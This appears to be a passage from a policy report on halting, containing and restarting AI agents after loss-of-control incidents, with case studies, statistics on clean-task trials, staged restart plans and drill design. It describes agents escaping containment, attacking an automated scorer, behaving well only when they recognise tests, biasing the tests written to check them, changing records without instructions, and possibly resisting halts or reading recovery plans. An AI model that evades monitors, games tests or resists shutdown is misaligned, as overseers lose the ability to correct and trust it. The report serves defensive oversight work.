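| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | An account of what the agents did and what is still running |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | A judgment on whether the limits would now hold |
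| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public | News of damage that the operator can't see |

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment. The operator has to test whether the limits around its agents hold, and also improve on the old limits. Restoring them exactly would not be enough, even if they all worked again.

The agencies' first practice suggests what to verify. They want operators to give agents only the access a task needs and, where possible, to limit them to a short list of approved network destinations. Operators should look for anything an agent could use to outlast a halt, such as a hidden program, and for ways to copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored. Where possible, they should use each computing environment once and then discard it. Both people and AI systems should attack the controls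 before anyone relies on them, but AI systems should do so only where a breakout couldn't harm critical systems.

The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Operators should therefore put a second barrier behind each patch, since agents are likely to find other flaws. For example, before resuming its tests in July, OpenAI could have moved them to machines with no route to the shared service that the agents had been exploiting.

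Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do, and that people can't contain what they can't see. If that's right, the operator should test its monitors before its containment, because a week without alarms is little evidence that containment works if the monitors are faulty.

It is also somewhat unclear which events call for this procedure. The NSA's (2026) announcement of the guidance described control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The guidance itself also counts incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. An operator who relies on the announcement might skip the restart checks after an escape that did no damage. That would be a mistake, because the same weakness could do a lot of damage next time.

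### What to fix besides the fault

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, people who have switched a system off have not yet regained control if they don't know what it changed or can't change it back.

Before a restart, the overseer needs to audit everything the system did since the last time oversight can be shown to have worked. Starting from the first alarm is too late. If an alarm sounds on 20 July but the monitor last passed a test on 1 June, the audit has to cover seven weeks.

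Next, the operator repairs the damage by reversing what it can, removing any accounts or programs the system left behind, and telling the people affected. Some repairs, such as compensating a customer, can wait until after the restart, but the operator must repair anything the system would rely on before restarting it. For example, an agent that has corrupted a hospital's medication records shouldn't resume work if it would still treat those records as correct.

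Finally, the overseer has to quarantine any evaluation evidence that the system may have influenced. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this influence can build up without any intent to deceive. A coding agent writes software along with its tests and documentation. The agent later reads all this as background, and reviewers use it as their standard of what is normal. Over months, any bias in the agent's judgment gets into the tests that should detect it. Reviewers are also likely to read the agent's explanation of a change before they judge the change, so they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do.

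Quarantine can leave an operator with too little evidence when it needs it. If the agent wrote 400 of a company's 1,000 safety tests, only 600 remain usable until people have checked or replaced the others. Four engineers who each handle ten tests a day would need ten working days. The certifier can avoid the other problem without extra work by examining the changes before reading the agent's explanation.

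The fix may also invalidate old evidence. Developers often correct a model's behaviour by training it further, which produces a slightly different model. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a model upgrade immediately creates a gap in monitoring, because the company tuned its monitors to the previous version. The company therefore needs to test both the model and the monitors again after retraining. If the safeguards no longer match what the model can do, the company must either improve them or restrict the model to what they can cover. Restricting the model is often quicker, and it lets the company restart the model without waiting for a perfect fix.

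All this comes from public documents, and nobody has confirmed that any particular company's tests have decayed in this way. But an operator can find out fairly easily who or what wrote its tests, and should do so before an incident.

### How Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

The best-documented restart of a leading AI model took place in June 2026. Anthropic had released one very capable model in two forms. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, programs that sort requests, which sent anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

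On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Officials cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. They never published the order, its legal basis or any specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

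Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, access returned on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July. Perez, who gives this account, points out that the return was staged and depended on evidence, two features that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

Starting with Mythos 5 was sensible. It had fewer safeguards, but a small group of known users is easier to watch than the general public. The evidence is harder to assess because blocking one method doesn't show how many others would work. Perez's account names no independent body that tested the classifier, so the government and the company appear to have settled the matter between them.

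Because the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether the fix addressed them. If Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same things, 19 days without Fable 5 added very little safety and deprived defenders of a useful tool. But if officials knew of a more serious danger than they admitted, one classifier was probably not enough. A published order with a stated condition for lifting it would have let outsiders judge which was true.

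In August, OpenAI partially paused its Astra model on its own initiative. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, at least sets a public condition. If a model reaches the "critical" level, the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet that standard. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition is met. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, relays a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Days earlier, the company had announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one of its models.

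Anthropic faced an outside authority whose conditions were secret, whereas OpenAI faced public conditions but no outside authority. A regulator could both publish the conditions and have someone outside the company certify that the company has met them.

### An aircraft, a reactor and a power grid

Other industries have much more experience of restarting dangerous systems. Three cases from aviation, nuclear power and electricity supply differ greatly in how long the restart took and who had to approve it.

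| | Main conditions | Who certified | Time out of service | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | New flight-control software, rewiring, pilot training | The FAA, then other countries' regulators | 20 months in the United States | Aircraft by aircraft, each after a flight without passengers |
| Davis-Besse reactor | New reactor lid, wider equipment checks, changes in management and safety culture | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advised by a special panel | About two years | Under close inspection, with yearly outside assessments for five years |
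| Spanish and Portuguese grids | Stable voltage, and supply matching demand, in each area | The grid operators | About 16 hours | Area by area |

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing rewrote the program so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, but each airline had to modify its aircraft and retrain its pilots before flying the 737 MAX again.

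The FAA was partly responsible for the original failure because it had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. For the restart, it took back some of that work and inspected each newly built aircraft itself. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil carried out their own reviews. Chinese airlines didn't fly passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. These separate decisions were slow, but they meant that other countries didn't have to rely on the FAA's judgment.

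At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, workers discovered in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the coolant. The company could have replaced the lid within months, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a special panel with a restart checklist that also covered why the staff had missed years of warning signs. The review turned up other problems, including a design flaw in pumps that would have cooled the reactor in an emergency. The commission allowed the plant to restart in March 2004.

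Davis-Besse is the closest of these cases to an oversight failure. The hole was an equipment fault, but it grew because the people responsible for inspections weren't looking properly. If an AI company's monitors miss an escape for two months, patching the escape route is equivalent to replacing the reactor lid. The company would also have to explain why its monitors missed the escape for so long.

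The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds on 28 April 2025. Operators restored them by about four the next morning. To do this, the operators drew power from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric plants that can run without outside electricity. They then reconnected one area at a time, because adding too many customers at once could have caused another collapse. They followed plans they had already prepared, without a regulator certifying each step.

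Nobody yet knew for certain why the grid had failed, and the Spanish government didn't publish its explanation until June. In the meantime, Spain's grid operator kept more gas-fired plants running than before to help control the voltage. This is a useful precedent for an AI system that people can't do without. An overseer may have to let such a system resume before investigators have found the cause, and should keep it well inside its normal limits until they do.

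AI systems differ from all three in two ways. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas an aircraft flies the same whether or not an inspector is on board. A developer would also probably have replaced a halted model several times within 20 months. If the restart conditions applied only to that model, the developer could leave it switched off and release a successor with the same weaknesses. The conditions should therefore apply to the developer's controls and to any model that relies on them.

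A restart certificate also covers only what the certifiers examined. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA's long review of the plane's flight-control software did not address that kind of fault.

### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose a developer says it has fixed a fault and offers a series of successful trials as evidence. Statisticians have a simple way to judge it. If the system fails on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is

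(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of n clean tasks in a row is 5%, the failure rate p is approximately 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a run of n clean tasks would happen less than one time in 20. So after n clean tasks, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 clean tasks, that limit is 1 in 1,000.

At this limit, a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail ten times a day. The limit is higher if the trial is less reliable than it looks.

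| Result of a 3,000-task trial | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures | 1 in 1,000 |
| One failure | About 1 in 630 |
| No failures seen, but reviewers recognise only half of them | 1 in 500 |
| No failures, but the system recognises 90% of the tasks as tests and behaves well in those | 1 in 100 |
| No failures, but the tasks are 30 originals with 100 trivial variations each | As high as 1 in 10 |

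The certifier also has to know how many trials the developer ran. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-task trial by luck. If the developer makes a useless change after each failed trial and tries again, the system has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The certifier should therefore register each trial before it begins and count the ones that fail.

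The rule doesn't work if the system can always tell a test from real work, because even a million clean tests then put no limit on how often it fails outside them. Making the tests more realistic helps only if the system doesn't notice the remaining differences, and it is hard to be sure of that. The best remedy is to test the system on live cases, with nothing it does taking effect until a person approves it. Even then, the system may behave well because it can tell that someone is checking.

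Tests can also make a system look worse than it would be in normal use. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Without a scorer to investigate, they might not have attacked. The attack should still count, since companies also measure and reward agents at work.

For the worst failures, no practical number of trials is enough. Showing that a catastrophe happens on fewer than one task in a million would take three million tasks without one, and a reviewer who checks 150 a day would need about 90 years. Carlucci and colleagues reject numerical estimates for loss of control because no catastrophic case has yet occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature. For these dangers, the certifier has to rely on limits that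 hold however the system behaves, such as requiring a password it doesn't have.

### A staged restart

Uber's self-driving cars returned to the road in stages. Uber suspended its tests in March 2018 after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It resumed them that December in Pittsburgh, on a short route at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two employees in each car and no driving at night or in wet weather. Each limit made a crash less likely or less harmful.

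An office AI agent could return in a similar way. Imagine that a national pension office used an agent to process 10,000 claims a day, but halted it after it changed some claimants' bank details without instructions. Clerks can process 6,000 claims a day by hand, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a day. The office has finished its audit, corrected the bank details and had the agent retrained. An outside auditor certifies each stage before the next begins.

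| Stage | What the agent may do | Length | Clean tasks required | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process old claims on an isolated copy of the system | 2 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | Draft decisions on live claims, which clerks then make themselves | 6 days | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | Decide 3,000 live claims a day; payments wait 24 hours while reviewers check all of them | 10 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
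| 4 | Decide all 10,000 claims a day; reviewers check a random 500 | Open-ended | None | Reviewers keep updating it |

Each limit uses only the tasks from its own stage, because old claims on an isolated copy may be easier than live ones. If the office went straight from stage 1 to full service, the evidence would be compatible with ten failures a day, compared with one after stage 3. Most of the expense of a careful restart is paying reviewers, because stage 3 needs 20 people who can each check 150 claims a day.

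The agent can't change bank details at any stage, because the office has removed that permission from its account. This limit matters most in stage 4. An agent that behaves well only while someone is checking would pass the first three stages, then misbehave once most checks stopped. The random sample might eventually reveal the misbehavior, but removing the permission protects claimants from the first day.

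A rule that allows no failures is very strict. An agent that fails once in 10,000 claims has a 5% chance of getting through stage 3, and even one that fails once in 100,000 has about a 25% chance of being sent back. The office could decide in advance that a single minor failure, such as a misspelt name, extends the stage to about 47,400 claims, or 16 days. That keeps the limit close to 1 in 10,000, although the auditor's confidence in it drops from 95% to about 92%. A forbidden action, such as trying to regain the missing permission, should halt the agent at once, however good its record.

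If the developer retrains the agent again during the trial, the count should return to zero. Developers will dislike this rule, but without it the 30,000 clean claims could come from several different models, none of which had passed the trial.

### Restarting too early or too late

Waiting also harms people. The pension office's 18-day restart adds 42,000 claims to any backlog from the investigation, and some claimants will be unable to pay their rent.

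As a rough rule, another day of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a bad restart by more than c/L, where c is the cost of a day's delay and L is the cost of a bad restart. If c is $1 million and L is $500 million, the day has to lower the chance by more than 0.2 percentage points. It probably will early on, when testers are still finding faults, but it may not after two weeks without new ones. L should include the cost of a second halt, after which few people would believe a third assurance that the system is safe.

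The company loses money every day the system is off, while people outside the company may suffer most of the harm if it restarts too soon, so companies naturally press for an early date. Boeing, which lost about $20 billion over the grounding of the 737 MAX, repeatedly predicted in 2019 that approval was near. In December of that year, the FAA's head summoned Boeing's chief executive and told him that the schedule was unrealistic. The FAA approved the plane's return 11 months later.

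Regulators can give in to this pressure even when nobody bribes or threatens them. Before anyone found the hole at Davis-Besse, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 for an inspection. The commission let it run until mid-February, and its inspector general later found that it had done so largely to spare the company financial harm. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

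There is also pressure to keep a system halted for too long. An official may lose their job for approving a restart that goes wrong, but nobody is likely to blame them for the harm caused by a month of unnecessary delay. A regulator may also be tempted to use a halt as leverage over a company in another dispute.

Setting the conditions before the halt, or within days of it, protects against both kinds of pressure. A company that agreed to 30,000 clean tasks can't then argue that 3,000 are enough, and an official can't keep adding demands once the company has met the agreed conditions. New evidence may justify changing the conditions, but whoever changes them should publish the reason. The law could also require the certifier to answer by a fixed date. If no answer comes, the system would stay off or remain limited to its current stage.

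A good fallback makes a restart much less urgent. If the pension office's clerks could handle 9,000 claims a day instead of 6,000, the restart would add only 8,000 claims to the backlog, less than one day's work. The office would then have time to repeat a stage whenever the auditor had doubts.

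## Testing whether recovery plans would work

A pension office may plan for its clerks to process 9,000 claims a day while its AI agent is halted, but that figure is a guess until the clerks have tried it. Most other numbers in a recovery plan are also guesses, including the two hours an overseer allows for ordering a halt. Tests can replace many of these guesses with measurements, although an easy test can make a weak plan look reliable.

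### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examined preparations for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. Clarke called plans that have no chance of working "fantasy documents" and concluded that organisations use them as symbols of control to reassure the public and themselves.

BP had a plan of this kind when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and starting an oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. The plan discussed protecting walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf. It listed a marine biologist who had been dead for years as an emergency contact and a Japanese entertainment website as a source of equipment. Other oil companies' plans contained similar mistakes, copied from older plans for the Arctic. BP also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly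 500,000 barrels of oil a day, but skimming vessels collected only roughly 150,000 barrels in almost three months, about 3% of the oil.

A phone call would have revealed that the biologist was dead. To find out how much oil the vessels could collect, BP would have had to send them to sea in realistic weather.

Clarke chose extreme cases, and some disaster plans work, such as those Spanish and Portuguese grid operators followed after the 2025 blackout. Regular testing probably helped, since European rules require power plants that provide emergency restarts to test that ability at least every three years.

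### Five kinds of test

The table lists five ways to test a recovery plan, from the least realistic to the most.

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | An auditor checks the plan's contacts, contracts and legal powers | Dead contacts, expired contracts, missing powers | Whether the parts work together |
| Tabletop discussion | Decision-makers talk through an imagined crisis | Disputes over who decides, and information they lack | Whether the equipment works, or how long anything takes |
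| Simulation | Staff use their real tools on a copy of the system | Lost passwords, broken software, realistic working times | Whether staff would notice a fault they weren't expecting |
| Unannounced drill | Testers start a harmless fault without warning the staff | Unread alerts, and gaps at night or on holidays | How staff would cope with weeks of disruption |
| A day without the AI | Staff switch the AI off and do its work themselves | Hidden dependencies, lost skills, growing backlogs | Whether they could keep going for a month, or work from corrupted records |

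FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that a completed assessment can't show whether an agency's defences and response procedures will work together. Document review is still the right place to start, because it takes little effort and can catch simple errors, such as a wrong phone number, before people are woken at 3 a.m. for a drill.

The timing of a drill affects which failures it can reveal. A plan that works only during a 40-hour working week will pass every drill held on a Tuesday morning, but a fault at a random time has a 76% chance of falling outside those hours.

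Unannounced drills also carry some danger. On 11 September 2001, the US air defence command was in the middle of an exercise, and when civilian controllers reported a hijacking, a staff member asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". Testers therefore need an agreed phrase that means the emergency is real, and a way to end the drill at once. A hospital should also try an hour without its AI on a quiet ward before the whole hospital goes a day without it.

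### What AI exercises have found

CISA held its first exercise for AI incidents in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing a cyberattack that involved an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise helped CISA and the participating companies learn whom to contact in an incident. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents in January 2025.

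Later exercises involved much worse crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2025. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

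The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but didn't know which ones were riskiest or whether the government could shut them down. They thought the country had no detailed plan for such an attack.

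Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and only 17 were current or former officials. The games are therefore better evidence of which questions would come up than of how a government would answer them. Nobody tried to shut anything down, so the finding that the government would struggle to do so is the players' opinion.

Officials played a larger part in three European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account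 of the model's risks. In the second half, a rival model that anyone could download had the same abilities, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

Governments could fix the threshold problem fairly cheaply by agreeing on a trigger in advance. Independent evaluators would cost more, but the exercises suggest that a government without them would need them within hours.

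Girven counts 52 RAND sessions of this kind in about a year, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. These exercises train people to make decisions, but none measured how long a real halt takes. GovEvents' *AI Interrupted* advertised a June 2026 session on keeping a minimum service running when AI fails, but the session was a three-hour online discussion, so nobody had to run the service.

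AI companies publish little about their own drills. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also reports that the industry plans for a catastrophe mainly by educating members of Congress. This may help the companies influence the laws that follow, but it doesn't prepare them to stop their own agents. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but sets no frequency or pass mark.

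Businesses that use AI agents may be even less prepared. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders that theCUBE Research, a market-research firm, conducted for its own media group's summit. Only four had tested an AI incident scenario, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across their systems. The survey supports the view that such tests are uncommon, but it is too small to give a precise rate. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share of leaders who had tested a scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

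Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research compares this to companies that used to test switching to a backup system but not switching back. An AI drill should likewise continue until the usual system is running again, because that is when staff have to merge two sets of records.

### Choosing what to rehearse

Rehearsing only the most likely crisis can leave a government unprepared for a slightly different one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should build capabilities that are useful in many crises. They can do so without agreeing on which crisis is most likely.

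Their method starts with four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, the use of AI in biological attacks, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. To get a varied set of scenarios, they describe each class by three features with two values each, which gives up to eight combinations per class. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is concentrated in a few places or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself.

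They then list 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. With 28 scenarios, there are 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario.

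If a government searches the finished grid for capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries rank highest. If it counts only capabilities that can stop the crisis, containing a deployed model qualifies in 32% of scenarios, more than any other, while mobilising institutions qualifies in just 4%. Coordination is worth rehearsing first because it helps in so many scenarios, but a government that rehearses nothing else may have a well-organised response that can't stop the agent.

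In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated were necessary at once. If each of the 12 worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 54% of the time. The true figure could be higher if the capabilities share causes of failure, because their failures would then tend to coincide. Even so, a government could pass a separate test of each capability and still have a poor chance of stopping the agent.

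These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and treats its rankings as illustrative. The ratings cover what a government would need, so officials have to find out separately what it has, for example by running drills.

### Measures an auditor can check

An auditor can't do much with a statement that a drill "went well". The following five measures have definite starting and finishing points.

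| Measure | How to calculate it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the fault until someone who can act on the alert reads it | The testers' log and the time someone opened the alert |
| Time to a valid decision | From then until a person with the legal power to order a halt signs the order | The order, and proof of the signer's authority |
| Share of halt sites confirmed stopped | Sites confirmed stopped, divided by all sites where the agent or its programs were running | Network or power records that the agent can't edit |
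| Records restored | Share of sampled records that match a clean copy | The auditor's own comparison |
| Minimum service without AI | Work completed by staff, divided by the minimum agreed in advance | Finished cases, and how many days staff kept up the pace |

The share of halt sites is easy to overstate. In July 2026 OpenAI thought it had stopped every version of a model, but it overlooked one for six days. An auditor who divided by the number of versions on the company's own list would have calculated 100%. Testers can check for this by running a harmless copy that isn't on the list.

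Checking a random sample of records can also miss small-scale tampering. If 300 randomly chosen records all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. But if an agent altered 50 records out of a million, a random sample of 300 has only about a 1.5% chance of including one of them. The auditor should also check every record that independent logs show the agent opened.

### A drill that fails on one step

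Suppose a health service uses an AI agent to book hospital appointments. The agent runs at 12 sites, one of which belongs to a contractor, and the overseer has two hours to halt it everywhere. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, testers start a harmless dummy agent at each site. Staff switch off the real agent and book urgent appointments by phone for the rest of the day.

| Measure | Tolerance | Expected in the plan | Result of the drill |
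|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time to a valid decision | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Sites confirmed stopped within two hours | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Sampled records that match | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Urgent appointments booked without AI | 600 | 700 | 640 |

A deputy signs the halt order at 2.34 a.m., and by 3.29 the overseer has confirmed that 11 sites have stopped. Under their own plan, the contractor's night staff must check any halt order by calling the overseer on a number they already have, but nobody answers it until 7 a.m. The contractor then stops the agent, and confirmation arrives at 7.20, five hours and 20 minutes after the fault began.

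Both plans would pass a document review, because the overseer has the right contact details for the contractor, the contractor is sensibly protecting itself against forged orders, and the phone number is correct. A weekday drill would also miss the fault, because someone would answer the phone. The fault appears only when the two organisations use their plans together at night.

The average would also hide the slow site. Eleven sites took 89 minutes and one took 320, so the mean is about 108 minutes, within the two-hour tolerance. An auditor should report the slowest site's time, because an agent needs only one working site to keep doing harm.

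The overseer can fix this fault by having its duty officer answer the number at night. It should then repeat the call at 3 a.m. the following week, and run the whole drill again later in case the change has caused another problem.

Drills are much better at finding faults in a plan than at proving that it is reliable. A plan that fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of passing a single drill. Even passing ten drills in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the plan fails less than about 26% of the time. At four drills a year, those ten would take two and a half years, and by then many of the staff and most of the AI models would have changed.

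### Turning findings into changes

In an after-action review, held after a drill or a real incident, reviewers compare what people planned with what they did and ask why the two differed. In the example, the reviewers would find that the overseer had given contractors a daytime number and that nobody was responsible for checking it at night. They might also question whether any contractor should run the agent at hours when it can't verify an order.

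Reviewers can also learn from preparing a drill. CISA's findings from its 2024 exercise on attacks against cloud computing came partly from discoveries made while designing the scenario (*Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report*, 2024). Someone writing a drill that covers all 12 known sites may discover another while listing them.

Acting on a test's findings is harder than running the test. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had fully dealt with only eight. Each finding therefore needs a named owner, a deadline and a retest, and someone outside the organisation should see which findings are overdue.

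### Why candour needs protection

The agencies' October guidance asks for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, but as Hoefer warned, a candid report can also help someone sue or prosecute the company. Drill reports create the same problem before anyone is hurt. If a company writes down that its contractor can't be reached at night and doesn't fix the problem, a later victim's lawyer could use the report against it. A cautious company may respond by running easier drills or keeping the findings vague.

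Aviation has had a partial solution since 1976. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot explains that filing promptly protected the pilot's identity and gave limited immunity for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The system has received more than a million reports, according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a company newsletter. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

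In August 2026 an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would share information about AI incidents by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. TinyFish objects that the proposal calls for very detailed evidence but provides no neutral body like NASA to hold it and no legal immunity. An industry group can't grant immunity from a regulator's penalties, so legislators would have to provide it.

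Copying aviation exactly wouldn't work well either. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which company had filed an anonymous report. Immunity also protects a pilot from losing a personal licence, whereas giving it to an AI company could leave the company's victims uncompensated. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a voluntary, confidential system that requires as little information as possible. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead make reporting compulsory for AI systems already in use.

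Aviation protects some safety reports but also requires operators to report accidents, and AI regulators could do the same. They could protect reports of near-misses and drill failures, which harm no one, and apply ordinary reporting duties and liability once someone is harmed. The protection should end if a company doesn't fix a reported fault by an agreed deadline. Otherwise a company could report a fault, leave it unfixed, and remain protected.

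### What drills cannot show

Unlike the dummy agent in the example, a real agent might not stop when someone switches it off. If it had read the recovery plan, it would also have learned that nobody answers the phone before 7 a.m. The overseer should therefore keep its plans and drill reports on systems that agents can't reach.

Testers can make a drill more adversarial by having skilled people, or an AI model in an isolated environment, try to get around the halt. Even if these attackers fail, a more capable one might succeed, and a model that recognises the drill may not try very hard. Results from one organisation also may not apply to another. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA's two simulated cyberattacks this year had very different outcomes.

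*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Staff can rehearse recovering from the first kind, but drills can't prepare them to recover from the second because no response would succeed.

Scenario writers can't script a failure that nobody has imagined. RAND's players, for instance, had to assume that technology and politics would be much as they were in 2025. But halfway through a drill, testers can take away something the plan relies on, such as the backup phone line or the only person who knows how to use the search tool. This will show whether the staff can find another way to stop the agent and whether the rules allow them to use it, though it won't predict the next failure.
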